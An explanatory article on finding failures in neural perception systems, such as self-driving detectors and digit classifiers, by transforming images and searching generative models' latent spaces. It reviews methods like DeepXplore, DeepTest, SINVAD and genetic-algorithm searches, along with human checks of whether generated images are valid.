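# Finding failures of neural perception systems with generative models and synthetic scenarios

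## Perception failures and why testers generate images

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into labels, object positions or tracks. In a self-driving car, it processes camera images and data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In a hospital, it may outline a tumour on a scan. Most perception systems now rely on neural networks, which learn from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nobody can read the code and find the line that confuses a white lorry with the sky, so mistakes are hard to predict and testers have to look for them by experiment.

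Since about 2017, many test inputs have come from software as well as cameras. At first testers altered existing photographs. Later they used generators, neural networks that produce new images, video or lidar data like those they learned from, and searched the output for images that the system under test (the model or vehicle whose failures they seek) misreads. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 studies on driving alone. Misread images are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether any of them indicates a danger on a real road, which depends on how the vehicle processes the sensor data and acts on it.

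### From sensor to action

Song and colleagues describe two common designs for driving systems. A modular system has separate parts for sensing, perception, planning and control, while an end-to-end system turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Failures are easier to locate in the modular design, so our example is a modular car with a pedestrian in a dark coat stepping off the kerb ahead of it at dusk.

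The camera records a dim, grainy frame. A detector draws boxes around the objects in it and gives each one a label and a confidence score. The detector fails if it misses the pedestrian, puts her box in the wrong place, labels her a signpost, or draws a box around a shadow where nobody is standing. A classifier has the simpler job of giving one label to a whole image. Much research on test generation uses classifiers because their answers are easy to check.

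A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object and estimates its speed and direction. Even when the boxes are correct, it can swap two people who cross paths. It can also make up for brief detector misses, since many trackers keep projecting an object's position for a few frames after the detector loses it. The planner predicts where the pedestrian will go and picks a path and a speed. It can fail by choosing a path too close to her or by braking hard on an empty road. Finally, the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. It fails when the car does not follow the plan, for example because it brakes too gently on a wet surface.

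An error at one stage does not always affect the next. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten scores lower on ordinary metrics, but the car may still stop in time. Another detector may find her in every frame and score well, yet place her half a metre too close to the kerb and lead the planner to drive on. In the worst case, errors pass through every stage, as they did before an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

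An end-to-end system may output only the final command, with no bounding boxes or object tracks for the tester to inspect. Much of the early work on driving used such networks, which turned camera images into a steering angle.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

The usual way to test a network is to collect images, pay people to label them, set a random part aside and count the errors on that part. This gives a fair estimate of how the network does on typical input, but not on rare input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early study of automated network testing, used driving data with 5,614 test images. Suppose that one road image in 100,000 shows a person in dark clothes against a dark hedge at dusk. A random draw of 5,614 images then has about a 5.5% chance of containing even one such image, and one would not be enough to estimate a failure rate. Frames from a continuous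 drive also resemble each other, so a set of them is less varied than its size suggests.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the same point with a clown's red nose. A network that distinguishes faces from cars might wrongly treat a red nose as a sign of a car, and ordinary testing would probably miss the error because randomly chosen pictures rarely contain red noses. Collecting more pictures helps only slowly, and someone has to label each one.

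### Pixel changes and neuron coverage

By 2017 researchers could already produce difficult images with little effort by making adversarial examples. These are photographs with small pixel changes that an attacker calculates so that the network misclassifies the result. The changes are too small for a person to notice, so the original label still applies and nobody has to check it. This restriction also keeps the images extremely close to the originals.

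Pei and colleagues wanted larger changes and a wider sweep, and they borrowed an idea from ordinary software testing, where code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. For neural networks that figure means little. In most of the networks they examined, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. They therefore proposed neuron coverage:

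neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

Their tool starts with several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree. It then changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases this score:

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x), with the sum over every network k except j

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that image x belongs to the original class c. Network j is the one the tool tries to make disagree with the others, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. If the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the tool can find errors without human labels, but it misses errors that all the networks share.

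To keep the images plausible, Pei and colleagues allowed only certain changes, such as making the whole image lighter or darker or adding small black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. In one example, a steering network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly output a left turn for an image, but output a right turn, towards the guardrail, for a slightly darker version. The test did not involve a moving car, so the crash is an inference from one steering output.

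Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, kept neuron coverage as a guide and dropped the need for several networks. They applied nine transformations to road photographs (brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain) and checked a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the answer to a changed input should relate to the answer to the original. A car should steer much the same way with or without fog. Because no single steering angle is the only correct one, they allowed some slack and counted an error when

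(human steering angle − network's angle on the changed image)² > λ × the network's mean squared error on the original images

With λ set to 5, they reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours across three networks from a public contest run by Udacity, an online school. Checking by hand, they judged 130 of them to be false alarms.

The total depends heavily on the slack, λ. For the simple transformations (those other than rain and fog), the count fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Nearly two thirds of the errors, 4,112 of 6,339, came from one network in artificial fog. The experiment cannot show whether that network was dangerously weak in real fog or weak against the Photoshop filters that Tian and colleagues used to make the artificial fog.

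They acknowledged that inputs unlikely to appear in the real world may not be very useful, even if those inputs expose faulty behaviour, and that nature might not reproduce their rain and fog exactly. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the makers of DeepRoad, a later tool, argued that image filters cannot simulate complex weather, so they used a generator to produce the snow and rain.

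Neuron coverage has held up less well than the transformations. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately increased coverage in 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. For the naturalness of the images, 1 result showed a strong positive link and 44 showed a negative one. The defects were successful adversarial attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether coverage is linked to ordinary errors. However, the survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, cites work that found no significant link between neuron-output coverage and error rates on natural images. Some alternatives did better, including Surprise Coverage,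 which compares the network's internal response to a test image with its responses to the training data.

Newer measures also have this difficulty. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that the value of Neural Coverage, one of the leading newer measures, could fall by up to 10.42% when they changed only the order of the input images. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. A high coverage figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested a case like the pedestrian at dusk.

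### Three kinds of generator

Changing the pixels of an existing photograph produces only test images that are close to the original. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that this leaves large parts of the input space untested. Choosing pixels at random doesn't solve this. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* that even a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 256^(28×28) possible versions, roughly 1 followed by 1,888 zeros, and that the chance of generating a realistic one is close to zero.

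A generator avoids this problem by learning what realistic images have in common. It produces each image from a latent vector, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the list of pixels. The set of all such vectors is the latent space. The tester changes the numbers, and the generator turns them into an image. Three generator designs matter here, and the latent vector differs slightly in each.

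A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a region of the latent space, described by a mean and a spread. Training picks a random vector from that region, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. The training loss penalises poor reconstructions and regions that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Because the vector is picked at random, the decoder has to produce similar images from nearby vectors. The encoder can supply a latent vector for any real photograph, so a test can begin from a photograph with a known label.

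Byun and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits in a two-dimensional latent space. Digits of the same class cluster together, but the 4s and 9s partly mix, and a vector from the mixed area may produce an image that looks like both. Images from points far from the centre may also look unreal, because the decoder learned from hardly any examples there. The point (3, 3), for example, is about 3,000 times less likely than (1, 1) under the bell-shaped distribution.

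In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into an image, while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training them against each other improves both. A conditional GAN also takes a class label as input. A basic GAN has no encoder, so a test normally starts from a random latent vector rather than a photograph. GAN training does not enforce smoothness as VAE training does, but the generator's output varies continuously with its input, so a small enough change in the latent vector changes the image only slightly. GAN images often look more realistic than VAE images, but training can be unstable and end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of images and a tester who does not notice never sees the missing kinds.

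A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to an image step by step until little of the picture remains. To make a new image, it starts from noise, which serves as the latent vector, and gradually removes it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, removes the noise in a compressed space, guided by a written prompt, and a decoder then converts the result into pixels. If the tester keeps the prompt and all other random choices fixed, a slight change to the starting noise usually gives a slightly different image.

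This smoothness lets search algorithms move step by step towards images that the system misreads, but it does not guarantee that the class stays the same. On a path of small steps from a 4 to a 9, the classifier's answer must change somewhere, and whether the change is an error depends on what people see in the image at that point.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the system inputs that do not depend on its outputs. In a replay of a recorded drive, the next frame shows the road as the original driver saw it, even if the system under test brakes hard.

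In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs change its next inputs. A simulator moves the car after each command and draws the scene from the new position, so a small steering error can grow or correct itself.

### When a misread image shows danger

Suppose a generator produces an image of a street at dusk with a pedestrian in it, and the detector misses her. This is evidence of danger only if five claims all hold.

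1. The image is valid and its expected label is right. People must recognise the picture as a street scene, and they must agree that it contains a pedestrian. Maryam and colleagues illustrate the problem with three misread digits: a clear 9, a readable digit that is no longer the one the tester expected, and a scrawl that is no digit at all. Only the clear 9 counts against the classifier.

2. The model also errs on the real counterpart. A camera image of the same scene, with the same coat and the same light, has to cause the same miss. Otherwise the detector may have reacted to some texture that the generator leaves behind and no camera records.

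3. Such inputs are likely enough to matter. The relevant range is the operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and light for which the makers intend the vehicle. A shuttle that runs only at noon will not meet this pedestrian, whereas a large fleet that drives every evening may meet her often, even if she is rare on any single trip.

4. The error lasts. At 50 km/h, a car whose camera takes ten frames a second travels about 1.4 metres between frames, and a tracker can often bridge a gap of that size. If the detector misses her for two seconds, the car covers 28 metres. A single-frame test, which judges the output for one image without what came before or after, cannot distinguish these cases.

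5. The error changes behaviour for the worse. If radar picks her up anyway, or the car is already stopping for a red light, the missing box may make no difference. An open-loop test can show that the planner would have chosen a different path because of the miss, but seeing whether the car then recovers takes a closed loop.

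## Searching a generator's latent space for misclassified images

Latent-space search finds failures by changing the numbers from which a generator makes an image. Call the generator G, the latent vector z and the classifier under test C. The tester knows which class y the image G(z) ought to show, and looks for a vector z such that

C(G(z)) ≠ y

Randomly chosen latent vectors would eventually produce misclassified images, but an accurate classifier gets few of the generated images wrong, so most methods use its output to choose which vector to try next. The methods differ in where they start, how they move through the latent space, and their criteria for a successful result. Most of the experiments used small images of handwritten digits, which people can check at a glance, and none involved a moving vehicle.

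### The fitness function and the mutation rule

A classifier's last layer gives every class a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidences add up to 1, and the class with the highest one is the classifier's answer. Maryam and colleagues combine two of these numbers into a fitness function, a score for the search to lower:

fitness = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

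The fitness is close to 1 when the classifier is highly confident in the right class, 0 when that class ties with another for the top score, and negative when the classifier misclassifies the image.

Suppose a vector produces an image of a 4. The classifier's confidence is 0.55 for 4 and 0.30 for 9, and the other digits share the rest, so the fitness is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. After a small change to the vector, the confidences are 0.41 for 4 and 0.44 for 9. The fitness is now −0.03 and the classifier answers 9. Without the confidences, the search would have much less information to guide it. A change that lowers the confidence in 4 from 0.55 to 0.50 leaves the answer at 4, but the fitness falls, so the vector has probably moved in a useful direction.

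New vectors come from a mutation rule:

z′ = z + δ · ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, one for each number in z, and δ is the step size. If the numbers in z follow the same distribution, a δ of 0.01 moves the vector by about 1% of its length in a random direction. Most random directions don't help, so the search has to try many and continue from the best.

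### A genetic algorithm, step by step

Maryam and colleagues do this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst and recombines the rest.

1. The tool takes one latent vector, the seed, whose image has a known class. For a VAE it is an encoded test image, and for a GAN or a diffusion model it is a random vector with a class label or a prompt. If the classifier already misreads the seed image, the tool drops it, because the aim is to find a small change that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

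2. The mutation rule produces 25 altered copies of the seed.

3. The generator draws all 25 images, the classifier reads them, and the tool computes each fitness. If the lowest is below zero, the tool returns that image and stops.

4. Otherwise it keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness.

5. It then adjusts the step size. If the best fitness is the same as in the previous round, δ doubles. If not, δ returns to its initial value. The ten survivors stay in the population, so an unchanged score means that none of the new vectors was an improvement. Ten such rounds in a row multiply δ by 1,024.

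6. Fifteen new vectors fill the empty places. Each takes its first part from one survivor and the rest from another, with the cut at a random point (crossover), and then mutates.

7. Finally, the tool clamps the new vectors: it pulls any number that lies outside the range observed during the generator's training back to the nearest limit. The next round begins at step 3, and the search gives up after 250 rounds.

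Vectors of four numbers can illustrate step 6. Cutting the survivors (0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.9, 0.5, 0.6) in the middle and joining the first half of one to the second half of the other gives the child (0.2, −1.1, 0.5, 0.6). With δ = 0.1 and the random list (1.2, −0.5, 0.3, −2.0), mutation turns the child into (0.32, −1.15, 0.53, 0.40). Real latent vectors are longer, with between 100 and 16,384 numbers in the experiments of Maryam and colleagues.

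Clamping helps keep the search away from regions where the generator had no training and might produce meaningless images. But the limits apply to each number separately, so a vector with every number at its limit would pass, even though the generator may never have been trained on anything like it.

The search stops at the first negative fitness, so it typically finds narrow misclassifications, such as an image that scores 0.44 for the wrong class and 0.41 for the right one. This shows that the classifier's boundary between the two classes runs close to the seed, but it isn't evidence of a confident mistake.

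The search's success rate depends heavily on the size of its initial step. Maryam and colleagues tried the search on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, with two initial steps, one ten times as large as the other. With the small step, the search found a misread image for 4 of 99 VAE seeds, 8 of 99 GAN seeds and 44 of 87 diffusion seeds. With the large step, it found one for all 99 VAE seeds, 96 of the GAN seeds and all 87 diffusion seeds. Because the classifier was the same throughout, a success rate near 100% is weak evidence about a classifier unless the tester also reports how far the search had to go.

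### Distance to the nearest misread image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already made that distance the thing to minimise. They trained a GAN and added an inverter, a second network that does the work of a VAE's encoder. Starting from the vector of a real image x, they looked for

the z closest to inverter(x) for which C(G(z)) ≠ C(x)

The simpler of the two algorithms draws 5,000 random vectors close to the starting point and checks whether the classifier's answer changes for any of the resulting images. If none change the answer, it widens the search range by 0.01 and draws another 5,000. Once some do, it keeps the vector closest to the starting point among those that changed the answer. The algorithm uses only the classifier's answers, so it also works on classifiers that are not neural networks. But it is slow, because reaching a distance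 of 1.6 at these settings takes about 160 rounds and 800,000 images. The second algorithm starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it. It was about four times as fast, with similar results.

Zhao and colleagues used the distance to compare classifiers. A random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees (here five), classified 90.45% of the MNIST test digits correctly, and LeNet, an early neural network, classified 98.71% correctly. Over 100 test digits, the average distance to the nearest misclassified image was 1.24 for the forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and the distance was larger for LeNet on 78% of the digits. Across 80 classifiers that differed in size and training, the average distance rose with accuracy. This suggests that testers could rank classifiers without labelled images, at least for simple digits and as long as they use the same generator for all of them. Distances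 from two generators would not be comparable, since each has its own latent space.

But the method checks only whether the classifier's answer has changed, and a changed answer may be correct. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a small enough move in latent space leaves the image's class unchanged, and they acknowledged that this sometimes fails for larger moves. In their experiment with photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. When the picture now contains a tower, the new answer is arguably correct.

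### Gradient search with a fixed class

One remedy is to fix the class that the generator draws while the rest of the image changes. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) does this with a conditional GAN that has an auxiliary classifier, an extra network trained alongside the GAN to recognise the intended class. The paper also replaces blind sampling with a search that uses gradients, which the tester calculates back through the classifier and the generator. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to z lowers a score fastest. This search takes far fewer trials than random moves, but it requires access to the classifier's internals.

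The score to minimise, called the loss, has three parts:

loss = −log C_t + λ₁ · average of max(|z_i − z⁰_i| − τ, 0) − λ₂ · log A_s

C_t is the tested classifier's confidence in a wrong class t. As it rises from 0.44 to 0.90, the first part of the loss falls from 0.82 to 0.11. The second part keeps z near a random starting vector z⁰. Each number in z can move up to τ from its starting value before it adds to the loss. Without this part, every search for a given class might end at the same image. In the third part, A_s is the auxiliary classifier's confidence that the image still shows the intended class s. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three parts.

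Song, Kushman and colleagues ran the search on classifiers with strong protection against small pixel changes. Two of them had mathematical certificates, which guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool the first on at most 35.0% of digits and the second on at most 5.8%. For each of these two classifiers, the search produced 1,000 misclassified images per digit. People recognised the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first and 88.8% for the second, but for images of the digit 1 the rates were only 48.3% and 57.3%.

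These results show that protection against pixel noise gives little protection against newly generated digits. The results do not refute the certificates, as Song, Kushman and colleagues point out, because the certificates cover only small changes to existing images. The percentages also measure different things. The certified figure is a share of existing digits that an attacker might be able to alter successfully, while the 88.8% is a share of images that the classifier had already misread.

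A third classifier had adversarial training, which means it was trained partly on images with pixel changes designed to cause errors. The best published pixel attack fooled it on 10.4% of MNIST digits, and the latent search succeeded in 85.2% of cases. Song, Kushman and colleagues warn that this comparison is not direct either, because the pixel attack could make only small changes but could cause any wrong answer, while the latent search had to produce one particular wrong answer.

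They then tested five other classifiers on the images that had fooled this one and that people had accepted. The five classified between 77.1% and 95.1% of these images correctly, compared with 95.8% to 99.5% of ordinary digits. So most of the images exploited something particular to the classifier under attack. Such images are useful for testing one specific network but make a poor general-purpose test set.

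The auxiliary classifier is the method's weak point. It is also a neural network, so the search can lead to images that it misclassifies too. *AT-GAN* (2019), a later paper on generating such images, notes that passing this classifier does not guarantee that an image looks realistic to a person, so people still have to check the results.

### Searching for the decision boundary

Sometimes testers want ambiguous images. In ordinary software, faults often occur at boundaries, such as the point where a discount starts to apply, so testers try values on either side. A classifier also has a decision boundary, the set of images at which its answer switches from one class to another. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a VAE to search for images close to this boundary.

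A first experiment checked whether searching the latent space was worthwhile. The same simple search was run on an image's pixels and on a latent vector. Each run started from a random point and aimed for the same level of surprise in the network's internal response. Both reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced an image resembling television static, while the latent search produced a recognisable digit.

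For boundary images, Kang and colleagues switched to a genetic algorithm with a different fitness function:

- if the classifier still gives the seed's class, the fitness is infinite, so the search rejects the image;
- if the classifier gives another class, the fitness is the distance between the latent vectors of the new image and the seed.

Maryam and colleagues approach the boundary from the correct side and stop once they cross it. Kang and colleagues begin with large random changes, some of which land on the wrong side immediately, and then work back towards the seed. To speed this up, a later version of their algorithm resets randomly chosen numbers in the vector to the seed's values, so that the remaining changes are mostly those that affect the classifier's answer. A typical result is a shape that could be a 4 or a 9.

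*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), a longer version of the work, measured how close these images come to the boundary. The gap between the classifier's two highest confidences averaged 0.9957 for ordinary MNIST test digits, so the classifier was almost always certain, but only 0.0638 for images from the search. On ImageNet-32, a collection of tiny colour photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap fell from 0.1953 to 0.0423. This drop is smaller because the classifier was already unsure about most of the photographs. People also found the digits from the search more confusing than those produced by two pixel attacks.

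That last result suggests that the search stays among images that mean something to people, but a tester who counts such ambiguous images as failures will overstate how bad the classifier is.

Kang and colleagues found a use for the search that avoids this difficulty. They fixed a target class, such as 9, and measured how often the search could turn an image of another class into one the classifier assigned to the target. They call the share of successful attempts the class escape rate. It is high for pairs that look alike, such as 4 and 9, and low for pairs such as 3 and 4. They then trained networks on data in which they had swapped some labels between two classes, such as 0 and 1. They subtracted the escape rate of a network trained on clean labels from each network's rate to remove the effect of digits that look alike.

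The escape rate tracked the damage better than the error rate on the ordinary test set when few labels were swapped. With up to 10% of labels swapped, the share of swapped labels had a correlation of 0.877 with the escape rate on MNIST, compared with 0.525 for the test error rate. On ImageNet-32, the correlations were 0.829 and 0.454. Once at least 20% of the labels were wrong, the test set revealed the problem about as well. No single image has to count as a failure here, because the evidence is how often the search succeeds. This evidence also suggests a specific repair, since the developer can check the labels of those two classes.

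### Does the search beat random sampling?

Few of these experiments compared their search method with drawing latent vectors at random. Byun and colleagues did, and random sampling performed better.

Their generator stacked two conditional VAEs, which take a class label as a conditional GAN does. In an ordinary VAE, the encoder's vectors do not quite fill the bell-shaped distribution from which testers later draw, so some random draws land in regions the decoder never learned. The second VAE learns the actual distribution of the first one's vectors. A random draw then passes through both decoders and is more likely to give a clean image.

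The search rewarded classifier uncertainty and plausibility. Uncertainty was included on the theory that an unsure classifier makes more mistakes. Byun and colleagues measured it by running the classifier repeatedly with random neurons switched off and recording how much its output varied. The plausibility score is highest at the centre of the latent space and falls towards the edges. A swarm of candidate vectors moved through the space at once, each guided by its own progress and the swarm's.

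Both methods were used to search for 1,000 misclassified images for each of two classifiers, one for MNIST with 99.15% accuracy and one for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with 92.71%. Images that looked unrealistic or did not match their label were then discarded.

| Data and method | Images generated | Time | Valid images out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
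| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |

The search found misclassified images at a much higher rate than random sampling. On MNIST, the classifier mislabelled nearly one in three of the search's images, compared with about one in 300 random ones. But measuring uncertainty takes many runs of the classifier per image, while a random draw takes one, and generating an image with a VAE takes almost no computation. The search also drifted towards images that the classifier was uncertain about because they were poor images. The search took about 3.5 seconds of computing per valid MNIST image, while random sampling took about 0.5.

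The time people spend checking images matters more than either figure. Checking an MNIST image took 1.7 seconds, so checking 1,000 took about 28 minutes, longer than either method needed to generate them. A method that yields twice as many valid images per thousand therefore saves people work, even if it has to generate a hundred times as many images.

Byun and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to the fitness function they used. The confidence gap used by Maryam and colleagues needs only one run of the classifier per image, so it might do better against random sampling. Random sampling would also do less well with a slow generator or a classifier that rarely fails. Still, given this result, later work should compare its count of misclassified images with the number that random sampling would find using the same amount of computation, since the count means little on its own.

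### The generator sets the limits

A search can find only images that its generator can produce, and a misclassification it finds may be due to a flaw in the generated image rather than in the classifier. Kang and colleagues measured this second effect. They encoded and decoded ImageNet-32 test images with a VAE, without any search, and gave the reconstructions to a classifier for ten of the classes. Its accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% on reconstructions from a large, elaborate VAE, and 32.6% on reconstructions from a simple one. Reconstruction by the simple VAE alone therefore cut accuracy by about half.

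The same thing happens on a small scale with digits. VAEs with very short latent vectors turned one oddly written 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9. These VAEs handle typical digits well but fail on unusual ones, which testers most want to explore. Kang and colleagues point out that a generator also inherits the gaps in its training data, so a kind of image that was rare in training will also be rare in the tests, even if the generator copies images more accurately.

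Byun and colleagues ran into these limits when they moved towards real applications with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and TaxiNet, a set of runway pictures for a system that helps aircraft taxi. The generator could not reliably produce realistic images for either, so they reported test results only for digits and clothes.

Larger generators have since made it feasible to search for misclassified photographs, though the search can take more rounds. Maryam and colleagues used the same genetic algorithm with three generators to find misclassified images of pizza, a category in ImageNet, which is a large collection of full-sized photographs. Of 100 starting images from each generator, the classifier recognised 25 from the VAE, 99 from BigGAN (a large conditional GAN) and 73 from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Starting from the recognised images and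 using the larger step, the search took an average of 2.6 rounds with the VAE, 47.9 with the GAN and 12.5 with the diffusion model.

The VAE's apparent efficiency is misleading, because a short search can result from a poor image as easily as from a weak classifier. Maryam and colleagues attribute the efficiency to the VAE's smooth latent space, but they also note that its images are of lower quality. If an image is so blurred that the classifier barely recognises it, a slight change is enough to get it misclassified.

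Counting rounds also leaves out how long each one takes. On the computer used in the study, the GAN drew an ImageNet picture in about 21 milliseconds and the diffusion model in nearly two seconds. At 25 pictures a round, one successful search takes roughly 25 seconds with the GAN and ten minutes with the diffusion model. The gap is wider for digits, where a search takes under half a second with the VAE and more than ten minutes with the diffusion model. A tester with a fixed amount of computing time has to decide whether better pictures are worth having far fewer of them.

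All of these methods change only the generator's input vector, so the tester has little control over what changes in the image. One step may alter the shape, colour and background together. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) instead changed the activations passed between the inner layers of a conditional GAN. The early layers mostly determine an image's broad layout and the later ones its colour and fine texture, so the tester has some control over the kind of change by choosing which layer to alter. This control is still coarse, because no setting corresponds to a specific change such as "a darker coat", and someone has to look at the finished image to see what the search has altered.

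## When a generated image is a fair test

A latent-space search counts an image as a success whenever the classifier's label differs from the seed's, before anyone has looked at the image. If the seed was a 4 and the classifier labels the new image a 9, the image may still be a clear 4, but it may also have become a 9 or a tangle of strokes that nobody would call a digit. The classifier has made a mistake only if the image is still a 4.

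*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. A further condition, label preservation, requires that label to be the one the tester expects. The clear 4 meets both conditions, the 9 is valid but doesn't have the expected label, and the tangle is invalid.

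Ordinary software can often reject a meaningless input. A square-root function, for example, can raise an error when given a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any image of the right size, so one trained only on animals will label a picture of a car as an animal.

Validity also differs from realism. An edited photograph of a dog may look very odd but still be recognisable as an animal, and a perfectly drawn 9 is useless if the tester expected a 4. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated images from its diffusion-based tool up to 90% more realistic than those from earlier tools. That is a useful improvement, but testers still need to count how many images match their intended labels.

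### The oracle problem

Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. For a photograph in a labelled collection, the oracle is the person who labelled it. Nobody has labelled a generated image, so the tester gives it the seed image's label and assumes that small changes to the seed have not made that label wrong. This assumption is fairly safe for faint pixel noise but riskier in latent space, where the search changes the strokes.

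DeepXplore avoided the problem by comparing several networks. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, instead make a weaker claim about each failure. They count a failure whenever the classifier gives different answers for the original and changed images, but they call this a sign of instability rather than a definite error. Even this claim requires the changed image to keep its meaning, since a good classifier should change its answer when a 4 becomes a 9. They therefore also measure the distance between the two images in a representation space, but a short distance does not guarantee that a person would read the same digit.

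### People check the misread images

Maryam and colleagues had people check the images their genetic algorithm found. The experiment covered five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers cropped from photographs (SVHN), small images of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizza. For each task, a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model each supplied 100 seeds. They ran the search once with the small initial step and once with the larger one.

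The 364 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Two of them looked at each misread image and either chose the class it showed or answered that it did not belong to the domain. Every survey contained one image with an obvious answer, to catch people clicking at random. An image counted as valid only if both assessors placed it in the domain.

The table gives the results for the larger step. Each cell lists the number of misread images, how many of those the assessors confirmed as valid, and how many of the valid ones had also kept their label.

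| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

With house numbers generated by the diffusion model, the classifier recognised 95 of the 100 seeds. For each of those 95, the search found an image that the classifier labelled as a different digit, a success rate of 100%. Only 22 of the 95 images were confirmed as valid, and only 4 of those still showed the seed's digit, so just 4% of the images found were confirmed errors.

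With pizza, the classifier recognised 73 seeds, and the search again succeeded on all of them. All 73 resulting images were valid and 63 still showed a pizza, so 86% of the 73 were confirmed errors. The pizza search found nearly 16 times as many confirmed errors as the house-number search, but a tester who counted only misread images would have thought it less productive, 73 to 95.

Across the 15 combinations in the table, the search found 1,104 misread images. The assessors confirmed 687 as valid, and 363 of those (about a third of the 1,104) had kept their label.

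Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between pizza and house numbers. A few altered strokes can turn one digit into another, and the crops often include parts of neighbouring digits, whereas a slightly altered pizza usually remains a pizza. The settings may also have contributed. Maryam and colleagues made the diffusion model follow its prompt less closely during the search than when it produced the seeds, so the prompt did less to keep images in their intended class.

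Step size made a large difference when the diffusion model generated house numbers. The small step produced 66 misread images, of which 15 were usable, meaning they were valid and had kept their label. The larger step produced 95, of which 4 were usable. The difference was much smaller over all the tasks, where 38% of misread images were usable with the small step and 33% with the larger one. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps do harm in general.

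With the larger step, the GAN produced the most usable images for both kinds of digit, and the diffusion model produced the most for the other three tasks. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced 37 usable images and the GAN produced 5. That is about seven times as many, not the 32 times given in the paper's text.

### Images on which people disagree

The other 73 house numbers from the diffusion model include images that both assessors rejected and images on which they disagreed, but the published counts do not separate the two groups. Maryam and colleagues included disagreements in the total but did not count them as valid, so the 22 valid images and 4 confirmed errors are minimum figures.

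Leaving out disputed images is reasonable when the aim is to judge the classifier, because misreading a digit that two people read differently is hardly a fault. But the search moves toward the boundary between two classes, where people are also likely to be unsure, so leaving these images out hides how often the method produces ambiguous images.

Riccio and Tonella also removed disagreements from the total, which raises their percentages. For one tool, they had 100 generated house numbers. The two assessors agreed on 74 and judged 67 of those valid, which the paper reports as 90% validity. Under the counting rule of Maryam and colleagues, the same answers would give 67%, so validity percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

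### Pixel changes and latent changes compared

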